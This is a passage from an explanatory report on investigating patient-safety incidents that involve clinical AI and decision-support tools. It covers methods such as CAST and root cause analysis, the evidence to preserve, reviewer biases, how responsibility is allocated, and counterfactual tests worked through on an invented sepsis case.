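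These percentages are not error rates. The survey was small, the respondents may not be typical, and ECRI's announcement does not say whether anyone checked that the outputs were wrong. The most informative figure may be the 35% (about 43 people) who could not say whether they had met a wrong output, because overseeing safety is their job. Some of those who answered no may also have met one without recognising it.

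Over-reliance makes under-reporting worse. In experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice, and a clinician who believes the advice was right has nothing to report. Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong outputs a month and clinicians catch 60 of them. If they report half of those, the hospital receives 30 reports. A year later they trust the tool more and catch only 20, so reports fall to 10. The tool is no more accurate, and 80 wrong outputs a month now get past the clinicians instead of 40, but anyone judging by the number of reports would conclude that wrong outputs had fallen by two-thirds.

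## How do hospitals investigate an incident involving an AI tool?

Hospital staff who investigate a single incident can learn things that no report database holds, because they can interview the doctor, read the whole patient record and, if they act quickly, recover what the tool displayed. But two teams can reach different conclusions about the same event because one looks for the person who made the mistake and the other for the conditions that made it likely.

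### Root cause analysis

Hospitals most often study safety events through root cause analysis. A small team gathers the facts, finds where the process went wrong, asks why, and recommends changes. The team usually concentrates on systems such as staffing, equipment and communication. It seldom includes the clinicians involved, and it sends questions about their judgement to a separate peer review.

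This division works badly for diagnosis, where judgement is usually part of the problem. Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*, cite a series of 100 diagnostic errors, 74 of which involved problems in the clinician's thinking. They adapt the method as follows:

1. Staff decide whether the case involved a diagnostic error, without debating the label for long.
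2. They choose between a safety analysis and a disciplinary review. Graber and colleagues would send most diagnostic errors to safety analysis unless there was incapacity, deliberate harm or a pattern of reckless behaviour.
3. They assemble a team of about four to six people, plus the clinicians who treated the patient. Someone interviews the patient or family, who may also join the team.
4. Interviews start immediately, instead of within the usual 72 hours, because people soon forget how busy or tired they were. The team then works out which step of the diagnosis failed and why.
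5. The team recommends at least one high-priority change.

For the fourth step, Graber and colleagues recommend a fishbone diagram, which has the event at its head and groups of possible causes branching off. Their four branches are the case, the patient, the context of care and the clinician's reasoning.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia from the first section had a low sepsis score all night, and staff found her in septic shock in the morning. The team might write under "case" that she had no fever, and under "patient" that she was too confused to describe how she felt. Under "context", they might write that a nurse charted her breathing rate three hours late, so the score was too low, and under "reasoning" that the low score reassured the doctor. The diagram would include everything important, but it would put the late charting and the doctor's reassurance on separate branches, without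 showing that one led to the other through the score.

The suggested interview questions include what the clinician first considered, whether anything else came to mind, and how certain they felt. An investigator looking into an AI incident would also need to ask whether the clinician saw the tool's output before or after forming an opinion, what they took it to mean, and what they checked. The answers are the best evidence of over-reliance that most hospitals will get, but they come from people who now know that the tool was wrong.

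### Systems methods: SEIPS and CAST

SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, is a model of how people work in healthcare. Investigators who use it describe the people, their tasks, their tools, the physical environment and the organisation, and then ask how these affected one another. In the sepsis example, they would connect the nurse's workload (organisation) to the late charting (task), the low score (tool) and the doctor's decision (people).

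The model is meant to stop investigators from settling too quickly on a faulty device or a careless user. Amoore (2014), in *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events*, argues that this "device-or-user" habit is often subconscious, and proposes a similar scheme that covers the device, the operator, the patient and the supporting infrastructure. Most of the published incidents Amoore analysed with this scheme had several causes. But applying it to a database of 1,404 incidents yielded only 1,619 causes, or about 1.15 per incident. The more likely explanation is that short reports make incidents look simpler than they were, though the database incidents may have been simpler.

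CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory, treats safety as a problem of control. Anyone who controls something, whether a nurse, a laboratory or a regulator, needs feedback about its condition. Investigators draw a diagram showing who controls what and the feedback each receives. For each person or group, they ask which action or inaction contributed to the event, what that person or group believed at the time, and what feedback led to that belief. They then repeat the questions for whoever set up that feedback.

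*Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026) reinvestigates an incident that a US medical centre had already examined in a root cause analysis. The incident involved software that gave no warning, although it did not involve AI. Blood tests before surgery showed that a woman being treated for breast cancer had critically low cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who reviewed the tests missed the result, and so did the urgent care centre. A cardiologist outside the hospital noticed it more than a week later, and the patient recovered.

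The root cause analysis concluded that the first reviewer had rushed and lacked expertise in cortisol. The CAST team asked why that person thought the result was normal. The screen showed most abnormal results in red and normal ones in black, but the laboratory had set no flag for cortisol, so cortisol results appeared in black however low they were. The surgical department also scheduled 30-minute appointments back to back, with no time set aside for reading results. Staff could not tell the investigators how many common tests had disabled flags, though one estimated that 99.9% of flags were on. A software check found that flags were effectively disabled for 15% of common tests.

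The medical centre's fix introduced a new fault because it compared every cortisol result with the normal morning range of 5 to 25, although the normal afternoon range is 3 to 12. An afternoon result of 20 is too high but would not be flagged, while a normal afternoon result of 4 would be. Thomas and colleagues recommend separate morning and afternoon orders, and showing normal results in green so that black means only that a result was not checked.

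This example is persuasive but does not prove that CAST is the better method. Leveson developed CAST, and the team spent about 20 hours on interviews and 10 on analysis. A team doing a root cause analysis with as much time and curiosity might also have found the missing flags. The thesis *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* concludes that healthcare staff can feasibly learn CAST. A hospital would probably still reserve it for a few serious cases.

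CAST also produces a long list of contributing causes without showing how much each one mattered. In the cortisol case, the list runs from the reviewer to the regulator, whose inspectors disagreed about whether the rules required a flag.

### Decision-support rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The same MIT group studied decision support directly at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the forward-looking counterpart of CAST. Analysts using STPA ask the same questions about control and feedback, but before anything has gone wrong, so the study doesn't explain a particular incident. It shows what an investigator at the VA would find and what would be missing.

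Three or four people managed the VA's roughly 4,000 rules that set off alerts or gave guidance in its Oracle health record. The analysts' list of unsafe actions includes the health IT team not fixing a broken rule. The likely reason is that the team does not know the rule is broken, because it normally finds out only if a clinician chooses to submit a ticket.

The software recorded how often each rule fired and how often clinicians overrode it, but nobody had the job of using this data, and no group monitored false alerts. The overall override rate was about 90%, but this figure included informational messages whose only button was "OK". Detailed logs were available for only 30 days. The health IT team received no findings from root cause analyses, even when a rule had directly caused the harm.

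The most serious finding may be that nobody was responsible for a rule once it was built. Panels of clinicians asked for rules and the health IT team built them, and many groups wrongly assumed that the team remained responsible for them. When a clinical guideline changed, no one had to look for the rules that relied on the old version. The reasons for each rule were on file from its approval, but they weren't linked to the live rule. About a third of the rules came from the vendor, and some of these were several versions out of date.

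Harm can occur without any component failing, in which case an investigator looking for a broken part won't find one. For example, one rule copied a patient's latest weight into the field used for calculating doses. Hospital ward staff valued this because doctors often forgot to update the weight. But cancer specialists wanted the weight fixed for a course of chemotherapy. A routine visit to a primary care clinic could change it, so staff had to review the treatment plan again. If they missed the change, the patient could get the wrong dose.

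The study relied heavily on interviews and did not measure how often these weaknesses harmed anyone. The decision-support rules it covered change only when someone edits them or the codes they depend on. A machine-learning model can get worse just because the patients change, so a lack of feedback and ownership would probably matter even more for such a model.

### AI Morbidity and Mortality

None of these methods was designed for AI, and their standard questions do not cover details such as prompts and model versions. The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework of Mui and colleagues adds questions about these details. Its reviews have five steps: someone detects the event, staff fill in an intake form, they preserve the evidence, a panel from several disciplines reviews the case, and the hospital tracks the corrective action.

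The intake form has 12 fields that a busy clinician could complete. They cover a title, who reported the event, the setting, the tool, the user's role, the clinical context, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, what went wrong, the potential harm and the supporting literature. Investigators later establish the exact model version and settings, compare the approved use with the actual use, trace where the data came from, and ask whether monitoring should have caught the problem. If any of this information is unavailable, the review goes ahead, and the panel records the gap as a limitation and possibly as a weakness to correct.

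The panel then classifies the event in four ways, shown below for the methotrexate case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling a weekly drug as a daily one.

| Category | Question | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete records from the old clinic, and a pill bottle labelled for daily use |
| Mechanism | How did the AI or the workflow create risk? | The model deferred to the bottle and did not recognise the danger of daily dosing |
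| Clinical pathway | How was care affected, or how could it have been? | An unsafe recommendation that could have poisoned the patient if the doctor had accepted it |
| Corrective action | What should change? | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, a step to reconcile medicines, a warning about incomplete records, pharmacist review of risky refills, and monitoring of similar ones |

The automatic check would stop a daily prescription whether the error came from the clinic's records, the model or the doctor. So a hospital can often prevent a repeat without first working out how much each cause contributed.

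The evidence for the classification is thin. Two clinicians applied the four categories to five written cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials, SB and PM, match those of two of the paper's authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, and people who helped design a scheme are likely to agree on how to use it. The categories are also free descriptions rather than choices from a fixed list, and the paper gives no rule for how similar two descriptions must be to count as agreement.

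Even perfect agreement means little with only five cases. Each case contributed four of the 20 classifications, so they are not independent. Counted by case, the true share with full agreement could be as low as 48%. Even if all 20 classifications were independent, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 83%. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework prospectively.

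A more basic limitation is that all five cases end at the model's output. No doctor accepts, questions or rejects the advice, so the reviewers never had to decide how much of an error was due to the model and how much to the clinician, which is the hardest part of a real review.

### Would the categories separate overconfidence from over-reliance?

Incident reviews probably can't reliably distinguish errors caused by an AI tool's misleading certainty from other errors. Suppose a doctor signs a mistaken prescription for daily methotrexate. Misleading certainty is a plausible cause if the tool displayed 97% confidence, but much less plausible if it displayed 55%. The trigger, the clinical pathway and most of the corrective actions would be the same in both cases. Only the mechanism could differ, and the panel would have to describe both the model's confidence and the doctor's reliance on it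 under that one heading.

The terms can also be ambiguous. In one of the framework's examples, a patient gets too low a triage priority after a bystander's reassurance, and the mechanism is labeled "anchoring susceptibility". The suggested remedy is to test the tool against such reassurance, so the term evidently refers to the model's answer, but a reader comparing many reviews could easily think it means that a clinician anchored on the model.

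The intake form has no field for the tool's stated confidence or for the clinician's opinion before seeing the output. Mui and colleagues say that intake should record the action taken, but their table of 12 fields doesn't include it. Adding fields for the confidence displayed, the clinician's earlier judgement, and the checks the clinician made would let reviewers describe the model's and the clinician's parts separately.

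Even with a complete form, the panel could not tell whether the tool was overconfident, because overconfidence shows only across many answers. The panel would have to look up how often the tool had been right for similar patients when it displayed the same level of confidence.

### What staff need to save at once

Some of this evidence exists only briefly. A hospital therefore has to preserve it before anyone knows whether the tool contributed.

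| Evidence | What it can show | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including the record as it stood at the time | Whether the data were already wrong or missing | Staff correct or add to the record |
| Model version, settings and alert threshold | Which model produced the output | The vendor or hospital updates the tool |
| Output | The exact score, wording and stated confidence | A newer score replaces it, or someone closes the chat |
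| Display | What the clinician could see, including colours and warnings | A software update changes the screen |
| User actions | Whether the clinician opened, edited, accepted or dismissed the advice | Logs expire |
| Timestamps | Whether the clinician acted before or after the output | Logs expire, or different systems' clocks disagree |

A language model's input can include hidden instructions from the vendor or hospital and documents the software retrieved, as well as the doctor's question. Any of these can change the answer. A screenshot is worth taking even when the logs seem complete, because an alert can be logged as displayed when it was below the visible part of the screen.

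A model update can make a reviewer doubt a doctor's truthful account. Suppose a doctor follows wrong advice on 3 March, the vendor updates the model on 10 March, and a reviewer enters the same question on 15 March. The new version gives the right answer. Without a record of the old version and its output, the reviewer may conclude that the doctor misread the advice or asked a different question. The hospital also can't rerun the case on the model the doctor used.

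If the vendor withholds its logs, the hospital may know what the clinician saw but not why the tool produced it. A faulty input, a changed setting and an error in the model could all look the same to the hospital. The hospital's own records usually show what the clinician did, which can lead reviewers to attribute the incident to the clinician simply because there is more evidence about their actions. Hospitals could investigate better if their contracts required vendors to keep old versions of the tool and release logs after an incident.

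To investigate an AI tool's role in an incident, staff must first realise that the tool was involved. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* reports that Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, and that there is still no standard way to detect when AI has contributed to a safety event. Logs kept for 30 days, like those at the VA, will be gone if a review team first asks about AI six weeks after the event.

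### How reviewers go wrong

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. Suppose a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis. A reviewer who reads only that case sees a doctor who ignored a correct warning. But if only 10 of every 100 such alerts are correct, the doctor had already seen dozens of false alarms. Dismissing this alert without looking at the patient may still have been wrong, but the outcome does not prove it. The same bias affects judgements of the tool, since a wrong recommendation looks absurd to someone who already knows the right answer.

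Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result. Suppose two doctors sign the same daily methotrexate prescription. A pharmacist catches one prescription, but the other doctor's patient dies. The two decisions were equally good or bad. Graber and colleagues advise basing any disciplinary step on the decisions and actions, not on what happened to the patient. A hospital can also ask a doctor's colleagues to judge the record without telling them the outcome.

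Another common mistake is to end the investigation at the last person who acted. That person is easy to identify, and a reminder or a training course is a cheap remedy. Reviewers can test such a conclusion by asking whether other competent people would have done the same. In the cortisol case, urgent care staff also missed the result, and the surgeon and oncologist probably did too. When several people make the same mistake, the first person's haste is unlikely to be the main explanation.

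Everyone involved also has an interest in what the review finds. A vendor would prefer a finding of misuse, while a clinician may prefer a finding of software fault. A hospital may want to protect a tool it has just bought or avoid a lawsuit. Mui and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees reviews should be independent of the hospital's AI development and vendor relationships. This removes one conflict of interest, but the hospital may still fear being sued.

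### A false diabetes record in London

A 2025 case from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) shows how much an official explanation can leave out. Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a healthy man in his mid-20s was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day, and the two of them looked at his record together.

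It contained a summary written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for the record. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

An NHS representative called this a "one-off case of human error". A staff member who prepares summaries had noticed the mistakes and started correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

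"Human error" may be a correct explanation, but it describes only the last step. It suggests that automation bias was not the cause, because the person had checked the summary and seen that it was wrong. However, the software's error was also a but-for cause, since without the invented summary there would have been nothing false to save.

A fuller investigation would have examined why the tool produced the text. The address looks like placeholder text, so it may have come from a template or a test document, though nothing published confirms that. The investigation would also have examined why someone could save the uncorrected version so easily, how often distractions occur, and whether the false diagnosis had spread to other systems. A false diabetes code could enter a risk model and make that model's output wrong too.

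A single case cannot show that an error was a "one-off". To show that, the practice would have needed to compare a sample of other summaries with the original documents, and the published account mentions no such check. Other tools have made similar errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. An AI transcription tool dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.

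### Whom the public blames

Hospitals may have a reason to prefer human error as the explanation for an incident. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies from 2026 on how people react when medical care injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to pursue legal action when AI was involved than when the same event involved only a human doctor.

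The other study compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In the second, the doctor reviewed the AI's output. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to say they would complain, when the doctor worked in the third way.

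The university's account gives no effect sizes, so the differences could be small, and people may react differently to a real injury than they do in a study. Still, the researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. The results also suggest that a hospital could be tempted to reduce blame by describing its doctors as closely involved, even if they spend a few seconds approving each output. An incident reviewer should check that description against the logs.

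Surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy* show that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assign responsibility to developers and institutions. In a Romanian survey about dentistry, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Many respondents chose more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Opinions about who is responsible are not evidence of what caused any particular error.

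### Should the clinician be responsible?

There is a good case for holding the clinician responsible. The clinician can examine the patient, ask about the pill bottle and refuse the advice, none of which the developer can do from a distance. In the focus groups reported in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients also insisted that an identifiable physician answer for the decision, and the physicians agreed that they remain responsible. If responsibility were shared vaguely among a doctor, a hospital and a company, each might assume that another was checking.

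One argument against blaming the doctor, which the same physicians made, is that doctors answer for tools whose design and workings they do not control. According to the newsletter rationals, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warned in a June 2026 report that UK clinicians and the NHS could become a "liability sink" because product liability law does not clearly cover AI. The society has an interest in that argument, but the concern is reasonable. A doctor with two minutes per case cannot independently check everything a tool produces. Blaming that doctor also leaves the tool unchanged for the next doctor who uses it.

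*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether telling physicians they are responsible makes them more accurate. The study randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups. Each physician diagnosed 10 written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answer. The last column shows the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy; a smaller gap is better.

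| What physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and AI developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no clear difference, although with 24 physicians per group, the true effect could be anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 10-point rise. Equal sharing significantly worsened the confidence gap and may have reduced accuracy. These results give some support to each side of the argument. Reminders at the point of disagreement improved accuracy by 12.5 points.

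That improvement needs to be replicated before hospitals rely on it. Physicians in the equal-sharing and reminder groups both revised their answers more often than those told nothing, but the equal-sharing group ended up less accurate and the reminder group more accurate, which is hard to explain. None of the physicians faced real liability. The reminders also appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed, so they could not help when both made the same mistake, and physicians may start to ignore them after a few months.

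A clinician can be answerable for a decision without being its only cause, and some hospitals have tried to reflect this in their rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes one such set of rules, at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Developers are liable for harm caused by a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error they failed to fix. The hospital must train staff and keep audit logs. Clinicians keep final responsibility and are liable if they skip the required checks or override a correct recommendation. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, a panel that includes independent experts decides how to divide liability.

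The rules are clearer than most, but they could encourage over-reliance on the tool. A clinician who overrides correct advice is liable alone, while one who follows wrong advice goes before a panel that may divide the liability. An unsure clinician therefore has a reason to agree with the tool. The rules also require proof of a design flaw, which may be impossible once the vendor has replaced the model.

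## Which tests separate the causes in a single case?

To find what caused an error, investigators can change one part of the event at a time, such as the data or whether a clinician sees the score, and check whether the result changes.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that hospitals can adapt to separate the causes of a single failure. Auditors define what a tool is for, map how it could fail, collect data and documents, test the tool, and decide what to change. The main aim is to find failures before they harm anyone, but the same tests work after an incident. Liu and colleagues warn that staff who do not understand an AI system may blame its design for every error, even those caused by the input or the user.

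### An invented case

A 71-year-old man is on a ward with a fever and a cough. The laboratory measures his blood lactate at 4.5 millimoles per litre, which is high and can be a sign of sepsis. Since the hospital updated its record system a month earlier, software has treated every lactate as if it were in milligrams per decilitre and divided it by 9 before sending it to the sepsis tool. The tool therefore receives 0.5, a normal value, although the physicians' results page still shows 4.5.

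At 14:02 the physician opens an order for antibiotics. At 14:05 the tool displays an 8% risk of sepsis, below its 30% alert threshold. At 14:07 the physician cancels the order and decides to wait. By 20:00 the patient is in septic shock, and he gets antibiotics only then.

### Replaying and correcting the input

Investigators first run the saved input through the same version of the model. The result is 8% again, so the screen showed the model's real output for the data it received. If the replay had given 41%, they would suspect the display, a different model version or an incomplete copy of the input.

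They then correct the lactate from 0.5 to 4.5 and leave everything else as it was. The risk rises to 41%, which points to a data fault because the alert would have fired with the right value.

If the corrected risk had been 9%, the wrong lactate would not explain the missing alert. The model might give lactate too little weight, or the patient's data might not yet have suggested sepsis. Investigators would have to test the model on many patients to tell which. The 41% score does not show that the model is good either, because a poor model can give one patient a high score by luck.

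Liu and colleagues also recommend changing an input and observing the output. Investigators can do this without the model's code if they have a way to submit cases and receive results, which Liu and colleagues say developers should provide.

The replay must use the data as they stood before the physician acted, because an order for antibiotics can raise the score, as it could with the original Epic model. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* therefore used scores from 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

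A hospital's research database is not a safe substitute for the saved input. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021) tested a model that predicts bowel infection with *C. difficile* at the University of Michigan. They scored the same 26,864 hospital stays twice, once from live data and once from the research database, which received the data later and after more processing. The two scores usually agreed closely, but in 46 stays they differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those, the live system had failed to run on many days of the stay.

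The study also shows how to separate faults in the data feed from changes over time:

total fall in AUROC = 0.778 (database, 2019–20) − 0.767 (live data, 2020–21) = 0.011

part due to time = 0.778 − 0.783 (database, 2020–21) = −0.005

part due to the data feed = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The model ranked patients slightly worse in live use because of the data feed, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Its probabilities also became less accurate, but mostly because of changes over time.

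Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with values from the database to find which data were responsible. Replacing the medication history helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. These replacements are equivalent to correcting the man's lactate, but across thousands of patients.

### Why language models need repeated runs

Unlike the sepsis model in the invented case, a language model may give different outputs for the same input. Mui and colleagues note that its failures can therefore be hard to reproduce.

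Suppose a language model had advised the physician to wait. Investigators run the saved input 20 times, and the model advises waiting in 14. They then correct the lactate value and run it 20 more times, and the model advises waiting in 4. The wrong lactate value very probably made this advice more likely, but the model might have given it anyway.

If the investigators ran each version only once, the two runs would give the same advice 38% of the time at these rates, wrongly suggesting that the lactate made no difference.

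### How real data faults go unnoticed

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examined four similar faults in simpler decision-support rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the reminders declined slowly. The fault was discovered only in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. The researchers estimated that 9,774 reminders were missing, based on the pattern in normal periods.

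Another rule, for lead tests in two-year-olds, malfunctioned for 850 days. The log that staff kept by hand showed no change to the rule, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable. The researchers had to restore backup tapes from before and after the failure began. They found two extra conditions, apparently added by accident, that could never be true.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. The sample was not representative. Twenty-seven had experienced a malfunction. Eighteen reported that software upgrades had contributed, and the same number reported that changes to codes or data fields had. Most had learned of malfunctions from users, who are less likely to report a missing alert than a false one.

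*Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* describes a system that checked prescriptions for blood thinners. After an upgrade to the health record in May 2024, it could no longer evaluate new prescriptions.

Routine monitoring can shorten the delay. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that depended on the numerical result of an antibody test. When part of a laboratory machine broke in December 2023, results began arriving as scanned documents that the alert could not use. Staff found the cause the same day they noticed that their daily report listed no new patients. They then processed 305 people by hand over about eight weeks.

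A similar daily chart would reveal the hypothetical fault, because the average lactate reaching the tool would drop to a ninth of its usual value on the day of the update. A check for impossible values would miss it in this patient, since 0.5 is a normal lactate.

When performance declines gradually, there may be no such date. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes another approach, used on a model at the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers identified inputs that had changed substantially or had a strong effect on predictions. They retrained the model without those inputs and measured how much drift remained.

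### Was the tool overconfident?

The tool put the patient's risk of sepsis at 8%, and he had sepsis. This one case cannot show that the tool was overconfident, because even with a well-calibrated tool, 8 of every 100 patients with that score have sepsis, and he could be one of them. The same applies to any stated risk other than 0% or 100%.

Investigators therefore look at other patients whose displayed risk was between 5% and 10%. Before the update, 7% of them had sepsis. Since the update, 72 of 400 have had it, or 18%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 14% and 22%, which is above the displayed range. The displayed risks were too low, so the tool was overconfident that these patients did not have sepsis.

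The comparison needs enough patients. If only 10 patients had fallen in the band since the update and 2 of them had sepsis, the rate would be 20%. But even if the tool's 7% estimate were still correct, a group that small would include two or more cases about 15% of the time.

The rise to 18% could also have happened because the hospital started admitting sicker patients, so the investigators correct the lactates of everyone scored since the update and run the model again. Of the patients who now fall in the 5% to 10% band, 7% had sepsis. The overconfidence therefore came from the data fault, and the investigators should not count it as a separate fault in the model.

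If the rate had stayed at 18%, they would have looked for a group of patients on whom the model did badly. In a hip-fracture audit that Liu and colleagues describe, a model was wrong in 2.5% of all cases but in 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. Liu and colleagues advise confirming such patterns in a larger sample, because among enough small groups, some will look bad by chance.

This test also depends on the score being meant as a probability. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that a score of 60 from the second Epic model did not mean a 60% risk. With such a score, investigators can still check whether patients with the same score have sepsis more often than before, but they cannot call the score overconfident.

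### What the timestamps show

The physician opened the antibiotic order three minutes before the score appeared and cancelled it two minutes after it appeared. This suggests the physician intended to treat the patient and that the score changed the decision. If the physician had never opened an order, it would be much harder to tell whether the score had any effect.

However, clinicians cancel orders for many reasons. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, analysed a year of orders at a large US health system. Clinicians withdrew 259,171 medication orders, about 4.7%, within 30 minutes of placing them. In 31% of these, they quickly ordered the drug again with a change, such as a different dose. The physician in the invented case did not reorder, so a simple correction is less likely. But a colleague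 might have advised waiting, or a nurse might have mentioned an allergy.

Spector and colleagues recommend phoning clinicians soon after a cancellation to ask what happened, before treating the cancellation as an error. Investigators can do the same, ideally before the physician learns how the case turned out. They should ask an open question, such as why the physician cancelled the order, before mentioning the score.

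The log also has gaps. It may show that the physician opened the results page at 13:58, but not whether the physician read the lactate. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* reports that its logs did not show whether users had opened a view on purpose. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* recommends checking conclusions from logs against what clinicians do, with direct observation as the best check. Reviewers cannot observe this physician after the event, so they have to rely on the interview.

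### Asking clinicians who do not know the outcome

Investigators can also test how the score affects other clinicians. They give 20 clinicians the patient's record as it stood at 14:05, including the correct lactate on the results page, but do not say what happened next. Ten of them, chosen at random, also see the 8% score. Of those 10, 3 would start antibiotics, compared with 7 of the 10 who don't see the score.

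Random assignment makes the score a plausible explanation for the gap, but the panel is small. Even if the score had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The same percentages in two groups of 40 would be strong evidence that the score had an effect.

The panel cannot prove what the original physician would have done. Three of the ten clinicians who saw no score would also have waited, and the physician might have been like them. The panel members did not see the patient or have other patients waiting. They may also suspect that a case under review went badly, which could make them more willing to treat. Their responses are evidence of how such clinicians tend to act. The cancelled order adds evidence about this physician, and the two together make a better case for reliance than either does alone.

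The physician had started an order before seeing the score, so a closer test would ask panel members for a plan before showing them the score. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* compared ratings by auditors of clinical records before and after AI support arrived, so other changes could have affected the results. It suggests a related design for further research, which would randomly vary the order in which auditors work with and without AI, and delay or hide the AI's output.

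The panel also helps show whether other competent clinicians would have made the same choice, which reviewers need to know before they identify one person's mistake as the cause.

### Several causes can pass the but-for test

The investigators now ask whether the delay would still have happened if each cause had been absent.

| Cause removed | What would probably have happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
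| Wrong lactate | The tool would have shown 41% and sent an alert, and the physician would have kept the order | Replay with the correct value |
| Reliance on the score | The physician would have kept the order despite the 8% | Timestamps and panel |
| No check of the tool's data after the update | Staff would have repaired the fault before this patient arrived | Average lactate since the update |

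All three pass, as several causes did in the methotrexate case. Causes that pass the test may still have contributed unequally. Dividing responsibility among them would require another method, such as Shapley values, which assign each cause a share of the effect.

Some parts of the table have weaker evidence than others. The replay shows that the alert would have fired, but not that the physician would have acted on it. Showing a third group of panel members both the 41% figure and the alert would help test that.

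If the corrected score had been 12%, there would still have been no alert and the physician would probably still have felt reassured, so the wrong lactate would probably fail the but-for test. If the physician had cancelled the order at 14:04, before the score appeared, reliance on the score would fail the but-for test.

These tests explain a delay of about six hours, but none of them shows that earlier antibiotics would have prevented the septic shock. A specialist would have to judge from the patient's condition whether the delay caused the harm, and the answer might remain uncertain.

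### A remedy for each finding

Liu and colleagues distinguish the changes developers can make from those hospitals can make. Developers can retrain a model, move its alert threshold or change its instructions. Hospitals can correct the input, add human checks, restrict the tool to certain patients or stop using it. In the invented case, the hospital is responsible for most of the remedies.

| Finding | Remedy |
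|---|---|
| The correct lactate raises the risk from 8% to 41% | Repair the unit conversion and rescore everyone still in hospital |
| Sepsis in the 5% to 10% band rose to 18%, but is 7% with correct lactates | Suspend the score until the repair, and leave the model unchanged |
| The physician cancelled the order after seeing the score, and fewer panel members treated when they saw it | Show the lactate that the tool used beside the score, so that clinicians can spot a mismatch |
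| Nobody noticed the fault for a month | Test the tool's inputs after every update and chart them daily |

Misidentifying the cause could make matters worse. Suppose the hospital saw only the 18% and recalibrated the tool to show 18% where it had shown 8%. Once someone repaired the lactate feed, the tool would still show 18% for patients whose true risk was about 8%.

Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital stops using a tool. The hospital might have decided to suspend the score if more than 12% of patients in the 5% to 10% band had sepsis. That rule could have taken effect before the man arrived if staff were counting cases every week.

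### Where practice has not caught up

Researchers have used most of these tests separately, but no published review of a clinical AI incident appears to have combined them. Ötles and colleagues studied a model whose scores were never shown to clinicians, so clinicians could not have relied on them.

Lack of access is a major obstacle. Wright and colleagues could read the source code and interview the developers at Brigham and Women's because the hospital had built its own record system. They expect investigators at hospitals with commercial systems to need the vendor's help. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar faults across several organisations and record systems, so the need for access extends beyond one hospital.

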